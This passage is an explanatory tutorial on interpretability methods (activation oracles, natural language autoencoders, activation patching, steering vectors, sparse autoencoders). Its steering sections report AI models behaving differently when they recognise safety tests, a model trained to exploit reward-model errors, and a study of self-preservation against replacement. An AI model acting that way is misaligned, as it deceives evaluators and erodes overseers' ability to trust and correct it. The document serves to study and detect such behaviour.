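The vertical bars stand for length. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), the software adds (6, 8). It would also add (6, 8) if v were (30, 40), so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its length.

The training set contains about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle answers questions about a hidden system prompt, such as what tone the prompt specifies. In others, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text's sentiment, language or truth. In the rest, it predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it has received. This third kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from ordinary text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

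A good way to test an oracle is to ask it about something the text does not reveal. Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, each with a favourite food, sport and so on, and fine-tuned models on their biographies. They then gave those models only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about the person. The oracle came from the original model, which had not been trained on the biographies, so the oracle could not have learned the answers in its own training. It was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models, against about 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5.

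The oracles were therefore extracting some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong. Some of the errors may have occurred because the activations did not hold the facts in a robust form. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. In tests on models with hidden behaviours, oracles matched or beat the other internal methods in the comparison.

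*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies flaws in the original training data and proposes changes, including using activations from multiple layers, text written by the studied model, and a stronger injected signal. It predicts that the largest gains will come from improving the token-prediction task.

### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in words without being given a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a description, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. Both begin as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from.

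Without preparation, the verbalizer produces nonsense. The researchers therefore have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many text snippets, and they train the verbalizer to write each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token. The reconstructor learns the reverse. The main training then repeats four steps:

1. Take an activation h from a piece of ordinary text and scale it to length 1.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of h.
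3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector, and measure the squared distance from h.
4. Adjust the verbalizer to make descriptions with small errors more likely, and adjust the reconstructor to reduce its errors.

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). One description leads to (0.8, 0.6), an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and another leads to (0, 1), an error of 0.40. The verbalizer becomes more likely to write descriptions like the first. No step checks whether the description is true. A penalty for straying too far from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing helps keep the text readable.

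Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the mean activation gives 0. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A high score shows that the description carries a lot of information about the activation, at least for the reconstructor. A person might still misread the description, because the two models could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

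The score also does not show that a description goes beyond the text. Scores had already reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage of training, which used summaries that Claude wrote without seeing any activations. A description can therefore get roughly half of the final score by saying what the text is about. The missing 20% to 40% of the variance might also contain the information a safety researcher most wants. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, 6–7% of a concept's variance accounted for most of its effect on what the model reported.

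Stronger evidence comes from cases where the descriptions led researchers to something they could verify. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions suggested that, well before it wrote any Russian, the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples in the data.

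### What each method requires

| Method | To build it | To use it | Ready-made versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No training | An activation, the final normalisation and the output matrix | Any open-weight language model |
| Jacobian lens | Ordinary text and gradients from the final layer back to earlier ones | The same as the logit lens, plus one matrix per layer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and others |
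| Activation oracle | Training data, activations and a copy of the model to fine-tune | Activations and the trained oracle | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Natural language autoencoder | Ordinary text, activations and two copies of the model to train | An activation and the verbalizer; also the reconstructor for scoring or editing descriptions | Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |

Building any of the trained readers requires the weights or a developer willing to run the training. Using one requires much less, and Neuronpedia hosts the J-lens and both NLAs in the table. Neuronpedia's NLA interface allows each user 120 requests an hour by default, with up to 16 tokens per request (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Describing every token of a 1,000-token conversation would use just over half of the hourly limit.

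Fitting a J-lens without approximation takes one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream, or 4,096 per prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, although software can run many at once. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *jspace-lenses*, an independent project, uses 1,000 prompts but estimates the Jacobian from random projections to save computation.

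A ready-made reader may not suit a particular question. A J-lens belongs to one exact version of a model, and each of Neuronpedia's NLAs reads a single layer about two-thirds of the way through. The choice of layer can affect the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a model trained to exploit errors in a reward model, which scores answers during training. Descriptions from an NLA just before the midpoint referred to reward-model bias, but those from NLAs at two-thirds of the depth referred only to specific habits that resulted from it.

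### When a description is invented or copied

When the logit lens fails, it often returns gibberish, so the reader can tell that something is wrong. Oracles and verbalizers are language models, so they write plausible sentences even when those sentences misdescribe the activation. An NLA wrongly listed the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle, as mentioned in a text about Korean historical records. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained their own oracles, one of which answered a question about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks with an unrelated explanation that users chose the phrase "C4YOURSELF" because it was memorable. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer even at low confidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

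A true description can also be uninformative. Activations hold a lot of information about the preceding text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and base its answer on it, a problem called text inversion. If a user writes "I have been waiting for three weeks and nobody answers", the description "the user is frustrated" may be correct, but a careful reader could have inferred it from the message.

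As with probes, a researcher can check for this with a text-only baseline, here an ordinary language model that answers the same question. The text should stop at the token where the activation came from, since the activation cannot contain information from later tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect a model given the full text to do well on all five tests they used to track NLA training. These tests can compare NLAs, but they cannot show that reading activations is better than reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompts already worked well for detecting hallucinations.

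Information in a description may also come from the describer's own knowledge. The oracles in the biography test had no prior knowledge of the invented people's favourite foods, but a verbalizer that starts as a copy of the model under study inherits what that model learned in training. If its description includes a secret that appears nowhere in the text, the secret could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. Giving the verbalizer activations from unrelated conversations would help to distinguish the two. If the secret appears just as often in those descriptions, the original description is weak evidence about the conversation in question.

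Sampling several descriptions of the same activation is an easy way to catch random inventions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens, and that broad themes were more reliable than names or quotations. Researchers using an oracle should also reword their questions, because simple changes in wording shifted oracles' scores by up to 10% in the team's tests. A question like "Is the user Russian?" also gives the oracle something to guess from, which unprompted descriptions avoid. Agreement between samples doesn't prove that a description is correct, however, because a describer can make the same mistake every time.

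The most demanding check is to change what the description refers to and see whether the model behaves differently. With an NLA, the researcher can edit the description, have the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into vectors, and add the difference between them to the model's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end with "rabbit", changing the rabbit in the description to a mouse and editing related words to match. The edit worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This is only moderate evidence that the model had planned its ending, because adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might make the model more likely to say "mouse" in any context.

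In another experiment, researchers asked the model for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They edited the descriptions of the model's activations to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded. Adding the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The edit did not name the new answer, so the description had probably captured something about how the model represented the reward. If such an edit has no effect, the description could still be accurate, because the model may use the information at another layer or token, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt the activation badly.

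## Changing activations to find causes

Probes and written descriptions don't show whether the model uses the information they find. A researcher can test this by rerunning the model with the activation changed. Ablation removes the information, activation patching swaps in a value from another run, and steering shifts the activation in a chosen direction.

These experiments can support causal claims because researchers change only the activations they are testing and keep everything else fixed. In recorded activations, a number that encodes "European country" may rise and fall with many other numbers, any of which could cause the model's answer. If a researcher changes only that number and runs the same sentence again, the change must have caused any difference in the output. Because a neural network can process the same input twice, researchers can make this comparison on a single sentence,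 whereas a medical trial has to average over many patients.

However, the experiment shows only that this change affected this output, not that the model relies on that number when nobody changes it. Many mistakes in this area come from confusing the two.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation overwrites an activation with a value that carries no information about the input. Zero is the simplest choice, but later layers may depend on the activation's usual value. If one number in a head's output is always close to 5, setting it to 0 could break the model even though the number carries no information about the sentence. Mean ablation instead uses the activation's average over a set of texts, which removes what varies between the texts and keeps what is constant.

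Ablation also reveals little about which information mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example "The Colosseum is in", which should end with "Rome". A head whose removal spoils the answer might be handling the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the fact that a place name comes next. Activation patching can separate these with a second prompt that differs in only one respect:

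1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", and record the logits of "Rome" and "Paris".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one. In TransformerLens, a hook that returns the saved vector does this.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for other layers, heads and token positions.

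Because only the landmark differs, this patching finds parts of the model that handle it. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence would instead find parts that handle the language.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring the effect with the logit difference, here the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Researchers usually rescale it:

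score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch. The score is (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 0.75, so the patch restored three quarters of the difference. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) points out that scores can also fall outside 0 to 1. A patched difference of −2.6 would give −0.1, so the patch moved the answer further towards "Paris". Probabilities can hide such effects, because the probability of "Rome" in the corrupted run may already be so low that it can hardly fall.

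The scores of different components can overlap, so a score of 0.75 is not a three-quarter share of the effect. If one head passes information about the landmark to another, restoring either head might score 0.75, and the two scores would add up to 1.5.

### How GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used these methods to study how GPT-2 small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

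A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and choosing the other. To find out whether the model does something similar, Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output with path patching, which changes what one head sends to one later component and leaves its other connections alone. Ordinary patching lets the change spread through every later layer, so it doesn't show whether a head affects the output directly or through another head. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, none of them repeated.

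The team first looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits and found three that strongly favoured the right answer. At the final "to", these heads gave "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. They also copied whatever name they attended to, so the team called them Name Movers.

The next step was to find out why the Name Movers attended to "Mary" and not "John". Path patching led to four earlier heads. When the team patched all four, the Name Movers paid more attention to "John", so these heads normally suppress the repeated name. They in turn depended on heads that detect the repetition. The full explanation has seven kinds of head:

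| Kind of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token Head | The word after the first "John" | Copies information about "John" to that word |
| Duplicate Token Head | The second "John" | Attends to the first "John" and signals that the name is a repeat |
| Induction Head | The second "John" | Signals the same thing by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition Head | The final "to" | Turns the Name Movers' attention away from "John" |
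| Name Mover Head | The final "to" | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative Name Mover Head | The final "to" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover Head | The final "to" | Takes over if the Name Movers are missing |

These 26 heads form a circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all other heads with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference.

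They also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model detects repeated names, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. After they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

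The circuit was still missing part of the mechanism, even though it covered only one sentence pattern in a small model. If the circuit includes everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model should reduce performance by a similar amount in both. This held for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes of heads. But when the team searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads for which the two results differed by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when the team removed every MLP layer after the first.

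### Sufficient and necessary

In what Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising, researchers put a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising is the reverse: they put a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the activation it replaces was necessary for the answer.

The results can differ. Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B:

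| How the output depends on them | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Corrupt only A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| It needs both A and B | The answer stays wrong | The answer becomes wrong |
| Either A or B is enough | The answer becomes right | The answer stays right |

A researcher would miss A in the first case by testing only for sufficiency, and in the second by testing only for necessity.

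A component can also be sufficient because its output already includes what earlier components contributed. In another example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's clean output brings back the right answer, even though noising shows that the head was necessary too.

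### Attribution patching

The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so patching every head at every position takes 2,016 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one run on each prompt and one backward pass:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the current activation, a′ is its replacement and M is the measure of interest, such as the logit difference.

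The formula assumes that M changes in a straight line. Suppose M = 4a − a² and the patch raises a from 0 to 1. The gradient at 0 is 4, so the estimate is 4, but the true effect is 3. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) traces most of the error to this kind of curvature and proposes a second-order correction, which in this example is −1.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the estimated effects of connections between components only weakly matched the actual effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as they should have been. Attribution patching can also miss important components. *AtP* (2024) attributes some of these misses to attention heads that give almost all their weight to one token. A small change barely affects such a head, so the gradient is close to zero, but a full patch may move its attention to other tokens. The paper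 suggests recomputing the attention scores exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps.

For GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. Researchers can therefore use attribution patching to shortlist components and then patch the most important ones exactly. Testing some low-scoring components exactly is also worthwhile, since the estimate may have missed an important one.

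### Activations the model never produces

Combining parts of two real activations can create a vector that no input would produce. Suppose all normal activations for a category lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0). Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are within this range. But taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the range.

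Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such shifts with three common methods, including one that only moves activations along the average difference between two classes. The shifts are harmless if they don't affect later layers, but they are a problem if the unusual vector activates a normally inactive part of the network, because the experiment then provides evidence about a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

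Zhang and Nanda found signs of this in an older form of patching that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its word vectors. In a study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the noise made a group of early-to-middle MLP layers look more important, with a peak two to five times as high as when they swapped one landmark for another. In GPT-2 small, the noise made a Duplicate Token Head appear to harm the answer, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words instead of adding noise.

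### Components that compensate

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Someone relying on ablation alone might have concluded that the Name Movers hardly mattered.

They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between layers in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it for many later heads in the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B, though the repair was incomplete.

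When other components only partly make up for an ablated one, ablation usually still shows an effect but understates its size. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a head that adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. Measuring the head's direct effect on the logits, as Wang and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

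### Dependence on the prompts

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" may reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that detect that the answer should be a country, which do the same thing in both runs.

The method used to corrupt the prompt also affects which heads researchers detect. Zhang and Nanda looked for the known heads in the Mary and John task by measuring effects on the probability of the right name. When they swapped names, they detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition Heads. When they added noise, they detected no Name Movers and only two S-Inhibition Heads, but they did detect a Duplicate Token Head that they had missed with the swaps.

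The choice of example sentences also affects which circuit researchers find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that importance scores in GPT-2 small vary from input to input under exact patching. Small differences in these scores can move a component above or below the cutoff for inclusion in a circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits.

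The circuits can still be informative. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the ablation method, the corrupted prompts and the metric, and found that the resulting circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size (an instability of 0.27 against 0.42), but it covered only one model and one task. Anyone who publishes a circuit should say which prompts and settings produced it, and a component that appears under only one set of choices deserves little confidence.

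### Patching a direction the model does not use

Researchers often want to patch only one direction in an activation, since a whole vector contains many kinds of information. This can produce a convincing effect even if the model never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a tiny network that returns its own input. For an input x, the network computes three numbers and then an output:

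h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. The output ignores h₁, and h₂ is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in a value from a run on x = 3, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The patch uses the variation in h₁, which the output ignores, to switch on h₂, which is normally inactive. This gives the false impression that the patch has found where the network stores x.

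Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the output as intended. A direction in an MLP layer that Wang and colleagues had found unimportant seemed to encode the order of the two names. Patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire layer raised it by 8%. When the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, patching lowered the difference by only 13.5%.

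The same removal weakened the effect much less for a direction that DAS found in the residual stream. Patching that direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, enough on average to give the other answer the higher logit, and still lowered it by 127.5% after the removal.

These two checks are worth running on any direction found by training. Checking whether the patch makes an unusually large change is less useful because, according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a trained patch can activate a dormant pathway even if its change is no larger than the natural difference between two runs. The same paper cites a published reply to Makelov and colleagues arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. That may be true for someone who only wants to control a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model normally works.

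### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for comparing these methods. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

In the first track, each method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of connections, then 0.2% and so on up to 100%, and replaces the rest with activations from a contrasting prompt. At each size, it calculates how much of the model's logit difference remains. One of its scores measures how far this curve is from a perfect result across all sizes, so lower is better. These are some of the scores on the indirect-object task:

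| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The integrated-gradients version, which averages gradients over several steps between the two prompts, did best across the benchmark. Surprisingly, exact patching did much worse than an approximation of it on Qwen, possibly because it was so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples. Exact patching also measures each connection separately, while the benchmark removes many at once, and their combined effect can differ from the sum of their individual effects.

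In the second track, a method has to find where the model stores a variable, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. The benchmark then replaces the activations there with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the method has found the right place, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, DAS got the expected answer 65% of the time, compared with 58% for a selection of ordinary neurons and 55% for sparse autoencoder features.

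A good score in this track shows that a patch has the predicted effect. However, DAS also produced the misleading direction in GPT-2 small, so the score alone cannot rule out that the patch works through a dormant pathway.

Teams later competed on the benchmark in a shared task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several rankings and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the search for circuits, and that non-linear methods improved the search for variables. The second result is harder to interpret because theoretical work cited by Grant and colleagues suggests that a sufficiently flexible non-linear method could match a network to any algorithm, even one the network doesn't use.

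### Steering vectors

Steering adds the same vector to the model's activations whatever the input. The usual way to compute it is to record activations on two sets of matched prompts, one with a property and one without, and subtract the averages:

v = average with the property − average without it

h′ = h + αv

This is the same subtraction as in a difference-of-means probe. If the two averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), v is (2, −1). With a strength α of 0.5, steering changes an activation of (4, 4) to (5, 3.5). A negative α pushes the activation away from the property.

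*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) studied vectors that make models refuse requests or comply with them. Freezing all the attention scores made steering only 8.83% less effective across three model families. The vectors therefore seem to work mainly by changing the information that attention heads pass on, rather than which tokens they attend to.

Too much steering damages the model, so researchers have to find a strength that changes the target behaviour but keeps the text coherent, and then check what else has changed. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) proposes such checks, including tests of fluency, knowledge, social bias and whether the response still addresses the instruction.

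### Steering against test awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in the test than it would in deployment. Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Claude Mythos 5, and the model did not always mention it. Evaluators can try to suppress this awareness by steering the model's activations away from the concept "this is a test", then repeat the test.

Hua and colleagues tried this in October 2025 on a model they had trained to write Python code with type hints in tests but not in deployment. Type hints are notes on what kind of data a function expects, and here they were a visible sign of whether the model was treating a situation as a test. Steering made the model write code as if deployed, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was being tested. They computed the vector from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not depend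 on knowing about the type hints.

Other studies have had weaker results with steering vectors. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also used a model whose marker behaviour depends on whether the model seems to be in a test. Telling the model in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every dataset, and steering vectors worked less well than such prompts.

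*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) computed a vector from 16 pairs of phrases, such as "You are currently being tested:" and "You are currently being deployed:". Steering all 64 layers produced incoherent text, so the main experiment steered only some of them. On AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, steering towards deployment lowered the rate of mentioning being tested from 14.0% to 11.0% and the refusal rate from 31.0% to 23.1%.

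The drop in refusals has at least two possible explanations. The model may refuse more often when it recognises a test, so the lower rate would better indicate how it behaves in deployment. Or the vector may weaken refusal directly, which would make the model look more dangerous than it is. The small change in stated awareness gives the first explanation only limited support.

Random vectors help to rule out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B along a test-versus-deployment direction changed its behaviour on three tasks, while matched random vectors did not. Steering also modestly reduced accuracy on general tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering towards "evaluation" made models mention it more, but the size of the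 effect varied by model, and Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some steering strengths.

Steering in both directions can make a null result easier to interpret. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the approach of Hua and colleagues to test whether test awareness masked a tendency in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B to protect itself from replacement. Suppressing test awareness barely changed the model's self-preservation score. Increasing test awareness lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of responses with words about testing from 0.8% to 5.2%. The steering vector could therefore affect the behaviour, but the unsteered model may have had too little test awareness for suppression to make a difference.

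### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used steering in its safety assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners in April 2026. Anthropic looks for misbehaviour in simulated conversations, and a tool that translates activations into text had found signs in many of them that the model was aware of being tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), 7.6% of the model's turns showed this awareness, usually without the model mentioning it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The figure was roughly 0.3% in about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's internal use of the model for coding.

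To test whether this awareness affected behaviour, researchers computed three vectors from matched prompts. The vectors contrasted agents that recognise a test with agents that don't, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and agents that behave differently when observed with agents that don't. They subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the typical activation length in the middle of the model. Higher strengths produced too many garbled or otherwise unusual outputs. The controls were vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it.

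Suppressing the three test-related directions made the model mention testing less and misbehave moderately more. Cooperation with human misuse increased the most, while following harmful system prompts and deceiving users increased less. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the effects on power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with steering, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without it. When Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.7, the effect on deception was slightly larger but still modest.

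This is some evidence that the unsteered tests made Mythos Preview look a little safer than it was. It also makes a large hidden difference in behaviour less likely, but can't rule one out because steering this weak may leave much of the awareness in place. Anthropic ran the experiment on an early version of the model, with slightly different scenarios from those in its main assessment.

The train sentences control for the general disturbance that steering causes, but they don't rule out that the test-related vectors also contain something like caution. Subtracting caution would make the model more willing to help with misuse whether or not it recognised the test. Researchers could check this by applying the same vectors to harmful requests from real users, which the model is less likely to treat as tests. If compliance rose by the same amount there, the vectors would probably be weakening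 the model's caution directly.

A model may also notice when evaluators steer it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations, and the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it had not seen in training.

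## Finding features and circuits with Neuronpedia

A researcher has to find a direction in a model's activations before patching or steering it. Probes and steering vectors require a guess about what to look for, such as deception or test awareness. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of candidate directions, called features, from the activations alone. Neuronpedia shows what each feature responds to, and its attribution graphs estimate how features influence one another on a given prompt.

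### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to label. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) says the likely reason is that models need to represent many more concepts than they have neurons. Neuron activations are also rarely exactly zero, so it is hard to tell when a neuron is really responding.

The superposition hypothesis holds that a model gets around this shortage by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a toy model has to represent three concepts with activations of only two numbers. It uses (5, 0) for speed, (0, 5) for music and (3, 4) for France. The first number is then high for both speed and France, and the second for both music and France, so neither has a single meaning.

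### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of feature values f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind, define them as follows:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero values in f)

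The W's and b's are learned weights, and σ sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The first part of the loss falls as the reconstruction gets more accurate, and the second adds λ for every active feature.

In the toy model, the decoder's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder multiplies the activation by the same three directions, both b's are zero, and the threshold is 4.5.

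| Activation | Values before the threshold | Feature that stays active | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), speed | 5, 0, 3 | First, at 5 | (5, 0) |
| (0, 5), music | 0, 5, 4 | Second, at 5 | (0, 5) |
| (3, 4), France | 3, 4, 5 | Third, at 5 | (3, 4) |

The SAE could also rebuild (3, 4) from the first two features, at values of 3 and 4. But with λ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.0 for two active features and 0.5 for one, so training favours a separate feature for France.

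This only works when few concepts are present at once. If speed and music occur together, the activation is (5, 5), all three features pass the threshold, and the reconstruction is (9.2, 10.6). Real activations have thousands of numbers, which leaves more room for directions that barely overlap. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on activations from Gemma 2 2B, which have 2,304 numbers each. Between 80 and 320 features were active at a time.

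The loss does not measure whether a feature matches a concept the model uses. McDougall and colleagues therefore call the learned directions "latents", to distinguish them from the model's own concepts. Most other papers, and Neuronpedia, call them "features".

### Reading a feature page

Feature 26650 in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B is a good example of what visitors find on Neuronpedia. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University trained this SAE on the residual stream after layer 15 (the sixteenth), and it has 32,768 features.

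A feature page normally lists the texts on which the feature was most active, with the responsible tokens highlighted. Looking at weaker activations also helps, because a feature that responds to one concept at full strength may respond to a mixture of things at lower strengths.

The density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active. Neuronpedia gives 0.157% for this feature, or about one token in 640. That would be roughly 4,900 of the 3.1 million tokens of web text used for the page.

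The page also lists the tokens whose logits the feature raises or lowers most. Here the promoted tokens include "/fast", "fastest", "rapid" and "chóng", which is part of a Vietnamese word for "fast". They also include "éĢŁ", which is how the tokenizer writes the bytes of the Chinese character for speed. The suppressed tokens, such as "Continued" and "scope", have no obvious theme. These lists come from multiplying the feature's direction by the output matrix, as in the logit lens, so they leave out the effects of the remaining 16 layers.

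Other Neuronpedia pages are harder to interpret. One shows a feature that promotes "Den", "Denison", "denial" and "densities", which share three letters but no meaning. A feature in Gemma 2 27B promotes tokens that include fragments of Chinese and a closing tag from web code, and it is active on only 0.001% of tokens.

Three language models have written labels for feature 26650:

- GPT-4o-mini: "references to rapid changes and speed in various contexts"
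- Claude Sonnet 4.5: "phrases describing the rate or pace at which something happens or can be done"
- GPT-5: "phrases referring to speed, quickness, or accelerating the pace/efficiency of actions or processes"

A visitor can test these similar labels against each other by typing in new text and seeing where the feature activates. "The glacier moves slowly" describes a pace, so the feature should activate if Claude's label is right, but probably not if GPT-5's is. Under any of the labels, the feature should not activate on "The monk will fast until sunset". If it does, it is partly responding to the spelling of "fast".

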